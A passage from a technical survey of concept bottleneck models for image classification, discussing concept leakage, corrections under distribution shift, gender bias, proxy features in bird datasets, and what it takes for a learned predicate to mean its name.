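Removing leakage lowers accuracy whenever the concepts omit something the task needs, so it matters how much harm leakage does. Critics argue that corrections stop working, because replacing a concept's score also overwrites whatever else the score encoded. They also argue that explanations become misleading, because a person who reads the concepts doesn't see everything behind the answer. Their third objection is that models become unsafe when the data change, because the extra information may depend on patterns that held only in the training data.

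Parisini and colleagues illustrate the objections about corrections and explanations with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its concepts describe the tissue sample, such as the tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts do not cover. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its concept scores. A doctor then cannot tell why it recommends a treatment, and correcting the grade can change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

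Espinosa Zarlenga disputes these two charges. The paper accepts that leakage may do harm when the data change, but treats reliance on accidental patterns as a weakness of neural networks in general.

### The argument for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from the premise that real concept sets are incomplete, because labels are expensive and designers cannot foresee every property that a later task will need. Even models that get their concepts from a language model still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their concepts miss something in the image.

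A model restricted to such concepts is less accurate. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) measures the difference by comparing models trained with all the concepts in two datasets to models trained with a random quarter of the bird concepts (CUB) and a random tenth of the animal concepts (AwA2).

| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, a quarter | Animals, all concepts | Animals, a tenth |
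|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (soft, joint) | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| With a side channel | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |

The standard model loses 14.5 percentage points on the birds and 11 on the animals. The models that let other information through lose at most slightly more than two points.

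The argument also requires the value judgment that a large loss of accuracy is unacceptable even if it makes a model easier to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this a weak assumption and cites user studies in which people put accuracy first. It seems reasonable for many uses, but probably not all.

The remaining premise is that leaky models can still respond well to corrections. On a bird task with only 22 concepts, CEMs and models with a small side channel responded about as well as an independent model or better, and independent models leak very little. Corrections barely helped or harmed other leaky models, including joint models with logit concepts, models with a large side channel, and CEMs trained without random interventions. When Espinosa Zarlenga gave the same models all 112 concepts, corrections helped every model, though some only slightly. Leakage therefore doesn't necessarily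 prevent useful corrections, but the falling intervention curves of Havasi and colleagues are evidence that it often does.

### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Suppose the representation of each concept, Ĉᵢ, has two parts: C̄ᵢ, which an intervention replaces, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. Let R stand for all the residuals together, and let the subscript −i mean "all concepts except the i-th". The conditions are

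$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

$$\text{Localization:}\quad I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Sufficiency means that the residuals contain everything the image adds about the answer once the true concepts are known. Localization means that a concept's contribution to the answer is in the part that an intervention replaces.

In the earlier example of four equally common bird species, "black wings" is the only named concept and beak shape is the missing one. If the residual records beak shape, it and the wing part each supply one bit, so sufficiency and localization both hold. If the residual records the species, sufficiency still holds, but localization fails because the wing part adds 0 bits instead of 1. A head could then ignore the wing part, in which case correcting that part would not change the prediction.

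The definition works less well when concepts matter only in combination. Suppose the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two properties is present, each property is present independently with probability 1/2, and only one of them is named. The named concept alone carries no information about the answer, so localization requires its part to add 0 bits. If the residual records the missing property, as a designer would want, the named part adds 1 bit and the model fails the condition. The model passes if the residual instead records the answer itself, because the named part then adds 0 bits. Few real tasks are this extreme, but a model can evidently meet both conditions while its head ignores the named concepts.

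To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual loss, with a weight λ_int:

$$L_{int} = \mathbb{E}\Big[ L_Y\big( f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y \big) \Big].$$

Here g(x | C := c) is what the head receives after someone has replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The term therefore penalizes wrong answers that remain after a full correction. It needs only one more pass through the head and lengthened CEM training by about 10%. Independent training is the extreme case in which only this term matters for the head.

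A short proof connects the term to sufficiency. After a full correction, the head receives the true concepts C and the residual R. If the head is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is the remaining uncertainty about the answer,

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

Training cannot change H(Y|C), which depends only on the data, so minimizing the loss means maximizing I(Y;R|C), the information about Y that the residual adds to the true concepts.

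No such proof exists for localization, and the bird example suggests why, since a residual that records the species also brings this loss down to zero. Espinosa Zarlenga relies instead on the *simplicity bias* of neural networks, their tendency to learn simple solutions before complicated ones. If training keeps supplying the true value of "black wings" in a fixed place, the head can read it there more simply than the encoder can encode it again elsewhere.

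An experiment supports this hypothesis. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network without a concept loss, but added the full-intervention term by overwriting 22 of its units with true concept values. Afterwards, correcting those units improved the network's answers. The units also predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, where chance is 50%. The bias towards simple solutions seems real, but a model trained with a concept loss reaches roughly 94%.

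### A test with 500 unnamed units

The main test of the argument uses the CUB birds with seven of the 28 concept groups, which leaves 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a model with λ_int = 5, whose head receives the 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed units, and compared it with an independent model that has only the 22 concepts. Both heads are linear. To see whether the heads use the concepts in the same way, Espinosa Zarlenga counted how many of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species they had in common.

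| | With 500 unnamed units | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |
| Shared inputs among the five heaviest | 4.31 | 4.45 (between two training runs) |

The model with unnamed units is far more accurate, recognizes the concepts almost as well, and gains more from corrections. Its five most heavily weighted inputs, out of 522, are nearly the same as the independent model's. Without the full-intervention term, the overlap was only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why this model should not be called interpretable if the independent model is. He also reports similar intervention results on four other sets of images and concepts.

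The test is a limited defence of leakage, because its 500 unnamed units are a side channel. Corrections do not change them, and the 22 named scores may contain very little extra information. The results are less favourable when the extra information is in the scores themselves. On the animal data with a tenth of the concepts, joint soft models trained with the new term were more accurate than independent ones before any correction, but lost accuracy as corrections overwrote the scores.

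The high overlap of the weights is good evidence that the two heads rank the *named* concepts similarly, but it does not show how much of the answer depends on them. Suppose five concepts each have a weight of 1 for some species and all 500 unnamed units have a weight of 0.1. The concepts then fill the first five places, but if every input can range from 0 to 1, they can add at most 5 to the species' total, while the unnamed units can add up to 50. The named scores do lie between 0 and 1, but the unnamed units are unbounded, so a unit with large values could have a strong influence despite a small weight.

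The unnamed units seem to matter a great deal. The model that has them is 25.7 percentage points more accurate than the independent model, so for at least a quarter of the photographs, it is right and the independent model is wrong. Switching off the unnamed units, as Havasi and colleagues can switch off their side channel, would measure the units' influence more directly.

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) describes an image for which the small contributions decided the model's answer. The model correctly labelled the activity "frying". A concept's contribution is its weight times its score, and the largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". But 332 concepts contributed, and the smallest 307 contributions together were about as large as the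 top eight. When Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25, the answer changed to "cooking". A user who read only those 25 would have seen a convincing explanation that did not account for the original answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga also calls most claims that leakage harms interpretability unfalsifiable, because the people making them do not define interpretability. Parisini and colleagues, however, define a concept model as interpretable if its output can be "deterministically and uniquely traced" to the activation of meaningful concepts. Even if this standard is too strict, it can be tested. The model with 500 unnamed units fails it because two photographs with identical concept scores can get different answers.

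### Gender bias

A concept model could in principle make image classification fairer. If the head receives only concepts such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", its prediction should depend less on whether the cook is a man or a woman. Tong and colleagues tested this on 20,792 photographs from ImSitu, a collection of images of people labelled by activity, keeping only the 200 most common activities. Men and women appear almost equally often overall, but within an activity the more common gender accounts for 61.5% of the images on average. The language model GPT-3 proposed the concepts, and CLIP scored how well each one matched each image.

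Their measure, *bias amplification*, is how well one can guess a person's gender from the activity the model predicts, minus how well one can guess it from the true activities with just enough random errors added to match the model's performance. A positive result means that the model's mistakes are more strongly related to gender than random mistakes would be.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
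|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 30.74% | 7.12% |
| Ordinary network on CLIP's image features | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Concept model | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Concept model, strongest concepts only | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| Ordinary network with debiasing | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Concept model, strongest concepts only, with debiasing | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The bottleneck alone barely reduced the bias, although most of the concepts have nothing to do with gender. Tong and colleagues then looked for the concepts that best predicted gender. Some were obvious, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but "clay", "a mat" and "a goal" were also among the top ten for men or women. Removing the most biased concepts and retraining the model did not reduce the bias. Tong and colleagues attribute this to leakage through the remaining concepts. Setting the removed concepts to zero in the already trained model reduced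 the bias by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

Two other measures worked better. The first keeps only the k highest concept scores for each image and sets the rest to zero, which removes many of the small contributions. The second, *adversarial debiasing*, trains another network to predict the person's gender from the model's output and penalizes the model when the prediction is correct. Together they reduced bias amplification by 28% compared with the ordinary network, but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

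The evidence for leakage is indirect. Tong and colleagues measured gender in the predicted activities, not in the concept scores, and they had no true concept labels to compare the scores with. Some of the bias could come from accurate concept scores. If men in the data play football more often than women, even a perfectly accurate score for "a football" carries information about gender. With nearly 2,000 candidate concepts, removing about 50 would leave many such correlations for a retrained model to use. Whatever the cause, the predictions were biased even though most of the concept names were neutral.

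The result also shows a problem with benign leakage. The full-intervention loss rewards any residual information that improves the answer, so if gender helps to predict the activity in the training data, the loss rewards encoding gender just as it rewards encoding a missing concept. Espinosa Zarlenga is right that this problem is not specific to concept models, and the ordinary network in the table amplified bias more. But people often choose a concept model because they expect it to exclude such information.

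### Corrections when the images change

Espinosa Zarlenga had earlier led the main study of the third charge. The study tested what happens when a person corrects a model's concepts on images unlike those in training. In a noisy x-ray, for example, a radiologist may still recognize a bone spur that the encoder misses. The researchers trained models on ordinary images and then added "salt and pepper" noise, scattered black and white specks, to the test images.

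Noise reduced the accuracy of all the models before any correction. Once every concept was corrected, a standard concept model did as well on noisy images as on clean ones, but a CEM remained much less accurate on noisy images. The researchers call the CEM's failure to recover *leakage poisoning*.

In a standard model, corrections overwrite the scores with fixed values, so nothing from the noisy image reaches the head. A CEM's vectors and a side channel's values still come from the image after a correction, so they carry the noise and give the head inputs unlike any from its training.

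One proposed minimum standard is *bounded intervenability*. After a person corrects some of the concepts, a model should be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that uses only those concepts, whatever the images look like. Below that level, the user would get more accurate predictions by ignoring the image and using the corrected concepts alone.

Their own design, MixCEM, tries to use leaked information only when the image looks familiar. Each concept has two fixed vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", that are the same for every image. The model adds a residual vector computed from the image, but shrinks it when the concept prediction is uncertain:

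$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar c_i^{\,\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

H is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits. The model keeps 92% of the residual at a probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. Training also switches residuals off at random and penalizes wrong predictions that the head makes from the true concepts and fixed vectors alone, so the head learns to predict without the residuals.

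On noisy images, MixCEM mostly met the minimum standard. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and on a short stretch of the curve for a dataset of celebrity faces. Both datasets have unreliable concept labels. None of the other models designed for incomplete concepts met the standard most of the time. MixCEM's largest gain over a CEM, about 48%, came on the animal dataset with a tenth of the concepts. With all its concepts corrected, MixCEM exceeded the standard there, so some of the leaked information was still useful despite the noise. Its accuracy on ordinary images was within about two points of the best concept model's.

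The researchers also repeated Koh and colleagues' test with misleading backgrounds. When the models had only a quarter of the concepts and all of those were corrected, MixCEM was more than ten points more accurate than a CEM trained specifically to respond to corrections. But with the full set of concepts and no corrections, a model with probabilistic concept vectors did better than MixCEM.

The safeguard depends on the encoder becoming uncertain when an image is unusual, so an encoder that is confidently wrong would keep most of the residual. It also relies on an expert to recognize the concepts, but in some images the noise may hide them from the expert too. When the concept set was incomplete, corrections did not always bring MixCEM back to its accuracy on clean images.

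This weakens the defence of leakage for any use where conditions may change. The model with 500 unnamed units did well on images similar to its training data, but the full-intervention loss does not limit what those units do on images unlike that data.

### Do people benefit from seeing the concepts?

In the experiments so far, a computer that copies the true labels has simulated the person making corrections. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested real users in two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds.

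Bogani and colleagues assigned people to four groups. One group worked without help, another saw only the model's answer, a third also saw the concepts, and the last could change the concepts and see the answer update. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
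| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Most of the benefit came from the model's answer. Showing the concepts as well added only two or three points, which was not statistically significant overall. The concepts helped more when the model was wrong about an email. In those cases, people who saw them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

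People did tend to correct the concepts that were wrong. On the birds, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. Their answers were right for 88% of the birds where they changed at least one concept, and for 79% of the others. On the emails, where it is harder to say whether a concept applies, changing concepts did not help. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so. When they are excluded, accuracy on the birds rises to 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone, but the remaining participants may simply have been more careful.

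The studies do not show whether leakage harms users, because Bogani and colleagues did not vary it. They trained their models independently, so the heads could not learn a hidden code. But the heads received graded scores, while users saw only whether each concept was present, so the instructions warned users that the same set of concepts could lead to different answers. Even a model with little leakage can give an incomplete explanation if the display hides part of what the head uses.

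The small benefit from seeing concepts gives some support to Espinosa Zarlenga's priorities. If clean explanations add two or three points and restricting a model to its concepts takes away 25, most users would be better off with the more accurate model. But the result for the emails the model got wrong is evidence against those priorities. Concepts seem most useful for noticing the model's mistakes, and when leaked information causes a mistake, every displayed concept may still look correct.

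### When is a partial explanation enough?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that partial explanations are still useful, since experts also explain their judgements only in part. The paper adds that with incomplete concepts, even models without leakage cannot fully explain their predictions. This seems to confuse the model's answer with the correct answer. Incomplete concepts cannot fully explain the correct answer, but if a head receives only hard concepts, those concepts fully explain the model's answer, even when it is wrong.

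Espinosa Zarlenga sees no reason to prefer a clean model over a leaky one that is much more accurate. Parisini and colleagues would reject both if no one can label the missing concepts, because they think concept-based models don't suit such a task.

In the bird test, the concepts were incomplete only because Espinosa Zarlenga withheld three quarters of the groups. With all 112 concepts, Havasi and colleagues' best hard model identified 81.7% of the birds. The model with unnamed units identified 73.3%, although the two set-ups are not directly comparable. When the missing concepts are known and someone can label them, adding them is better than relying on leakage.

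It is harder to say whether leakage is harmful in the cancer example. A clean model that uses only the tumour's grade does not account for metastases, so its recommendations can be badly wrong. But its errors are predictable, and a doctor who has seen the patient's body scan can allow for them. A leaky model may be right more often, but the doctor cannot know whether its recommendation already takes the metastases into account, and might count them twice. A better design would add the scan result as a named concept.

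A partial explanation is probably enough for a birdwatcher who wants the right species and a rough idea of why. It can support the claim that the striped chest counted towards the answer. The claim that a person's gender played no part in an answer needs a complete explanation, because it is about everything the model used. Safety proofs rely on claims like this, which rule out other influences.

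## Can an accurate concept score track something other than what it names?

Even a model whose answers depend only on hard concepts can mislead its users, because the detector for a concept may respond to something else. Suppose that in some collection of photographs, the birds with black wings are exactly the birds with black heads. A network that detects black heads then outputs the correct 0 or 1 for "black wings" for every photograph. The black head is a *proxy feature*, a feature that occurs with the concept in the training data and that the encoder detects instead.

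This network and one that detects wings produce the same scores, so both have a concept accuracy of 100% and a CTL and ICL of 0. Conversely, a detector can leak information about the species without using a proxy. For example, one that responds only to wings could output 0.97 for glossy black wings and 0.99 for dull ones.

### Labels that describe the species

The usual version of the CUB bird data makes proxies very likely. Every photograph of a species carries the same 112 labels, so recognizing the species is enough to get them all right. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that a model could predict the species, look up its concepts in a table, and reach 100% concept accuracy. A detector that reports only what a photograph shows would do worse:

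| Photograph | Label for "black wings" | Detector of visible black wings | Detector of the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow in flight | yes | yes | yes |
| Crow with only its head in view | yes | no | yes |
| Crow with white wing feathers (a rare variant) | yes | no | yes |
| Cardinal on a branch | no | no | no |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 100% |

To see how often this matters, Saralajew and colleagues compared the species labels with the Mechanical Turk workers' judgements of each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs, and on 84% of those where the worker was certain. A standard concept bottleneck model agreed with the species labels on 94.8% of pairs, so it must have contradicted the workers on at least 13% or so, even if all its departures from the labels matched the workers' judgements. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can agree with the species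 labels on far more than 82% of pairs only by recognizing the species.

That conclusion is probably broadly right, but the 82% figure is uncertain. Only one non-expert judged each photograph, and some workers marked body and tail concepts as present when only the head was visible. In about 65% of the conflicts, the worker marked a concept as present when it was absent according to the species label, and hidden body parts cannot explain these cases. Some of them reflect real differences within a species, such as between males and females, and others must be mistakes. A careful expert might agree with the species labels more often than the workers did.

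The species labels also help hard concept models identify the birds. When Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the workers' judgements about each photograph instead, the best one identified only 37.5% of the birds. Noise in those judgements accounts for part of the drop, but the visible concepts are evidently much less informative about the species than the usual labels are.

A birdwatcher who recognizes a crow by its head can reasonably infer that it has black wings, even when the wings are hidden. But the birdwatcher will revise this on seeing a white wing, while a detector that responds only to the species will still predict black wings. The clearest test for a proxy is therefore an image in which only the proxy or only the concept is present.

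### Which part of the image matters?

Early evidence came from *saliency maps*, pictures that show how strongly each pixel influenced an output. Margeloiu and colleagues made them for training photographs whose concept both a joint and an independent model had predicted correctly. For "wing pattern", the highlighted pixels covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the saliency methods highlighted the leg. The independent model's maps were no better than the joint model's, so training on the task label cannot be the only cause. Margeloiu and colleagues show only a handful of maps and warn that existing saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept bottleneck models.

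Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, measured the distance between the most influential pixel and the body part that the concept names. In a model with a concept accuracy of 96.85%, the average distance was around 100 pixels, in images only 299 pixels wide. The maps of pixel influence for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" looked much the same, and the bird's eyes were often the most influential spot. The distance depends partly on how influence is measured. This average came from a method that tends to highlight whole regions, and the distance was about a third larger with integrated gradients, one of the methods that Margeloiu and colleagues had used.

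Hiding part of the image is a more direct test. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* hides either the region a concept names or that of an unrelated concept, then measures how much the first concept's score changes. Besides CUB, it uses artificial images of squares and triangles, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Images | Model | Change when the concept's own region is covered | Change when another region is covered |
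|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | Standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| COCO | Standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB | Standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |

In the artificial images, the shape in one position gives no information about the shape in another, so the standard model has no proxy to learn and responds to the right region. In the bird photographs, which region is covered makes little difference to the model's concept predictions. In one photograph from the paper, the model still predicts the tail's colour correctly after a black patch has replaced the tail.

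The same paper also reports a search for the most damaging change outside a concept's region. With seven-layer encoders, such changes moved the scores by more than 0.9 on average, even on the artificial shapes, where every model was 100% accurate. This probably has little to do with proxies, since those images contain none. It looks more like neural networks' general vulnerability to deliberately chosen distortions, which matters for safety but which varied training data will not necessarily fix.

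Covering a region has its own limitation, because it removes evidence without contradicting it. A person could also name the colour of a crow's tail when the tail is hidden. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) cites a more troubling case, in which a model reported "long tail with white stripes" for a bird whose tail was out of view. A user would expect to find the feature with that name in the picture.

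Saralajew and colleagues avoided saliency methods by using a network in which each feature depends on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels. A concept's score is its best match over all patches, so the source of the score is known exactly. They checked whether this patch was close to the named body part in photographs where the part was visible and the model had predicted the concept.

With species labels, the patch was in the right place for 80% of the head concepts but only 18% of the body concepts. Training the same network on the workers' judgements about each photograph gave 59% and 46%. Blurring gave a similar result. In the model with species labels, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of the concepts naming them by only 0.135.

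This is the best evidence that the labels create the proxy, because the two models in the first comparison differed only in their labels. The head is the most useful part for telling species apart, so it can stand in for every other part when the labels describe the species. The finding may not apply exactly to ordinary networks, whose features cover most of the image and can combine many cues.

For a CEM, whose network receives the whole image, blurring the named part lowered the concept score by only 0.034 but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The drop may be small partly because the score is a probability, which can stay close to 1 even when the evidence weakens considerably. Still, a user who watched only the concept scores would have had little warning that the predicted species would change.

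Proxies can also interfere with corrections. If the score for "curved beak" depends on cues to the species, a head trained on that score learns to use it as evidence about the species. When a user inspects the beak and corrects the score, the new value has a different meaning from the values the head was trained on. Saralajew and colleagues make this argument but did not test corrections.

### Do better labels help?

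Furby and colleagues' study of playing cards suggests that labels can solve the problem under ideal conditions. Each artificial image shows three cards. The concepts are individual cards, such as "four of clubs", and the task is to name the poker hand. In two versions of the data, the cards appear in many combinations. In a third, each of the six possible hands always consists of the same three cards, so the labels describe the hand as CUB's labels describe the species.

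Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in all three versions. With varied combinations, 70% to 80% of the positive influence on most concepts came from the right card. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30% to 40%, about what chance would give with three cards. With fixed hands, the share was low for most concepts. The two of hearts and the four of hearts appear only together, in the straight flush, so a network that confuses them never makes an error. The four of clubs appears in two hands, and the network did learn to locate it.

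Real images are harder. Furby and colleagues repeated the test on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest x-rays, using 13 findings such as "fracture" as the concepts. They compared the influential pixels with regions that radiologists had outlined. The saliency maps differed between findings when every x-ray had its own labels, but looked alike for all findings when they kept only x-rays with the same few combinations of findings. Even with individual labels, the share of influence inside the correct region peaked at just under 40%, and for "lung opacity" the labels shared by a whole class gave a better result.

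The labels in the x-ray test were not very good, so the test does not show how much good labels could achieve. A program had extracted them from written reports, and uncertain findings counted as present. The models' concept accuracy was only 75%. Some findings also occur together in patients, which better labelling would not change. If two findings are both present or both absent in 95% of x-rays, a perfect detector of one is 95% accurate for the other. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* proves more generally that an encoder can predict a concept accurately from other concepts alone if that concept is correlated strongly enough with several of them.

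More varied training data help. The same paper trained models on between a quarter and all of the available concept combinations, and looked for the largest difference in score between two images with the same label for a concept. This difference shrank as the number of combinations grew. With half of them, it was 0.06 on the artificial shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO.

On CUB, labels for each photograph shift the evidence towards the right body part, but they are so noisy that the standard model's concept AUC falls from 0.89 to 0.64. Even with these labels, the small-patch network of Saralajew and colleagues correctly located only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts. Labels apparently need to be accurate, describe the individual image, and cover many combinations, and the standard benchmark has no set of labels that meets all three requirements.

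### Showing the user the evidence

Some newer designs try to make a concept's evidence visible. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, cut each image into parts and match every part to one of a limited set of *prototypes*, example pictures taken from the training data. A table lists the concepts that belong to each prototype, and the model reads its concepts from this table. If only the prototypes x₁ and x₂ are listed as red, then

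$$\text{red} \iff (\text{looks like } x_1) \lor (\text{looks like } x_2),$$

where ∨ means "or". A user can look at x₁ and x₂ and decide whether they are in fact red.

The user can also repair the table. Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on coloured digits with some deliberately wrong labels, so that a picture of a 1 might be listed as a 5. Correcting such entries raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%, and deleting the affected prototypes raised it from 92.9% to 96.9%. The design's concept accuracy was close to a standard model's, at 90.0% compared with 89.9% on CUB and 78.5% compared with 81.3% on photographs of celebrities.

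The method is weakest on CUB, where proxies are the greatest concern, because Colamonaco and colleagues treat the whole photograph as one part. A prototype for "black wings" is therefore a picture of an entire bird, and a user cannot tell whether a new photograph matches it because of the wings or the head. Smaller parts narrow the possibilities, since the model cannot use pixels outside the part. But a neural network still computes the similarity, and the examples do not show which features that similarity is based on. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) follows a related approach for medical images, linking each concept to a location that the user can inspect.

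### What does it take for a predicate to mean its name?

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned colleagues against "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL for parts of a program. Envisioning's *Wishful mnemonics* (2026) explains that such a name suggests the part has an ability that nobody has shown it to have. With a neutral name such as "G0034", the programmer would still have to show that the part has the ability.

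One can apply the same test to the unit called "black wings" by renaming it G0034 and asking what evidence remains that it detects black wings. Some remains, because the unit was trained on labeled photographs of birds, whereas naming a piece of code UNDERSTAND is no evidence that it understands anything. But training makes the unit respond to whatever predicts the label, which may be the bird's head rather than its wings.

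Stevan Harnad's *symbol grounding problem* (1990) is the problem of how a symbol comes to be about anything. Harnad illustrates it with a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. A reader who knows no Chinese can go from one definition to the next forever without learning what any word refers to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes the problem as the question of how an AI system's internal states could be meaningful in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them.

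*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's solution as grounding a basic set of symbols in categories that a system detects through its senses, and composing all other symbols from these. A concept bottleneck model has roughly this structure. The encoder connects "black wings" to images, and the head combines it with other concepts. This connects the symbol to the world but doesn't determine which feature of the world it is connected to.

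The philosopher Jerry Fodor worked on this second half in the 1980s and called it the *disjunction problem*. Suppose a mental state occurs when someone sees a horse, and also when they see a cow on a dark night. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person hasn't mistaken the cow for a horse. Calling it a mistake requires a reason why the state means only "horse".

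Fred Dretske proposed that a mental state's meaning depends on what caused the state while the person was learning, when a teacher could correct errors. Fodor objected that a cow on a dark night would also have caused the state during the learning period, had one come along. The same objection applies to concept labels. If heads and wings always match in color in the training photographs, the labels are equally compatible with "black wings", "black head" and "black wings or black head".

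Fodor's own answer was that errors depend on correct uses but not the other way round. Cows cause the "horse" state only because horses do, and horses would cause it even if cows did not. By this standard, a score does not mean "black wings" if it responds to heads and would still do so if wings had no effect on it. Philosophers still disagree about whether the answer works in general. Engineers can avoid much of the dispute because they decide what the score is supposed to detect and only need to find out whether it does. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) likewise holds that when data permit several indistinguishable assignments of concepts, some further mechanism has to select the intended one.

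Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, offer a definition that an engineer could use. They picture a person with a set of knobs, each of which changes one property of the image, such as wing colour or head colour. The person turns the knobs and watches the model's scores. If one knob moves a score and no other knob does, the person can safely give the score that knob's name. Formally, a score Mⱼ is *aligned* if

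$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\big),$$

where G_π(j) is the single property that belongs to score j, Nⱼ is independent random noise, and μⱼ is a function that turns them into the score. The definition has two requirements. As long as the property stays fixed, the score must not change when someone forcibly changes the other properties. And as the property increases, the average score must either always rise or always fall, so that a person can follow what the score is doing.

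The black-head detector fails this definition because turning the knob for the head changes its score, while turning the knob for the wings does not. It fails even if heads and wings always match in the data, because the definition is about forced changes. By contrast, *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls a concept layer faithful if it has the lowest possible expected error on the task's inputs. The black-head detector meets that definition if heads and wings match in all of those inputs.

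Alignment alone is not enough for a predicate in a rule. An aligned score can fall when the wings are black, or rise correctly but stay below 0.5, so the true-or-false value can be wrong. Alignment also does not cover how the head uses the score.

### Four conditions

Putting these pieces together, a predicate such as "has black wings" seems to need four things in order to mean its name:

1. **Correct on the data.** On inputs like the training data, it is true when the concept is present and false when it is absent.
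2. **Correct where proxy and concept come apart.** It stays correct when the features that usually accompany the concept are missing, or appear without it.
3. **No extra content.** For someone who already knows whether the concept is present, the score reveals nothing more about the input, except perhaps justified doubt about the concept.
4. **Used by the head as the concept.** The answer changes with the score as it should change with the concept, and the head does not get the same information elsewhere.

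Different failures break different conditions. In this table, "open" means that the failure leaves the condition undecided.

| Failure | Correct on the data | Correct where proxy and concept come apart | No extra content | Used by the head as the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy feature | holds | broken | open | open |
| Leakage that the head uses | open | open | broken | broken |
| Leakage that the head ignores | open | open | broken | open |
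| Side channel that carries the concept | open | open | open | broken |

The "fur" and "tail" scores are both correct, but the gap between them also encodes whether the animal is a cat or a dog, and the head uses this leakage. If an encoder learns its concepts only from rules about the final answer, its scores can even be wrong on the data without anyone noticing, because there are no concept labels to check them against.

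The hardest condition to check is that a detector stays correct when the proxy appears without the concept, or the concept without the proxy. A detector for "pedestrian present" might respond to zebra crossings and do well on city streets, then miss a person who walks across a motorway. Testers can look for such images or make them, as Koh and colleagues did by shuffling the backgrounds of their bird images, but they can only test the proxies they have thought of. A detector that passes tests on heads and backgrounds could still respond to the kind of branch the bird sits on. This is a practical case of Fodor's problem, because any finite set of tests leaves open the possibility that the detector responds to "the concept or something else". Varying many properties independently during training, as in the card images, is probably better protection, because it breaks the link between the concept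 and all of those properties at once, including ones nobody suspected.

One might object that the conditions are too strict, because human concepts are vague too. Whether a belly is red or reddish-brown, for example, is a matter of judgement. Bogani and colleagues deliberately chose one task, judging emails, where deciding whether a concept such as "time pressure" applies is partly subjective. Marconato and colleagues add that concepts vary between people, since "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but meaningless to a patient.

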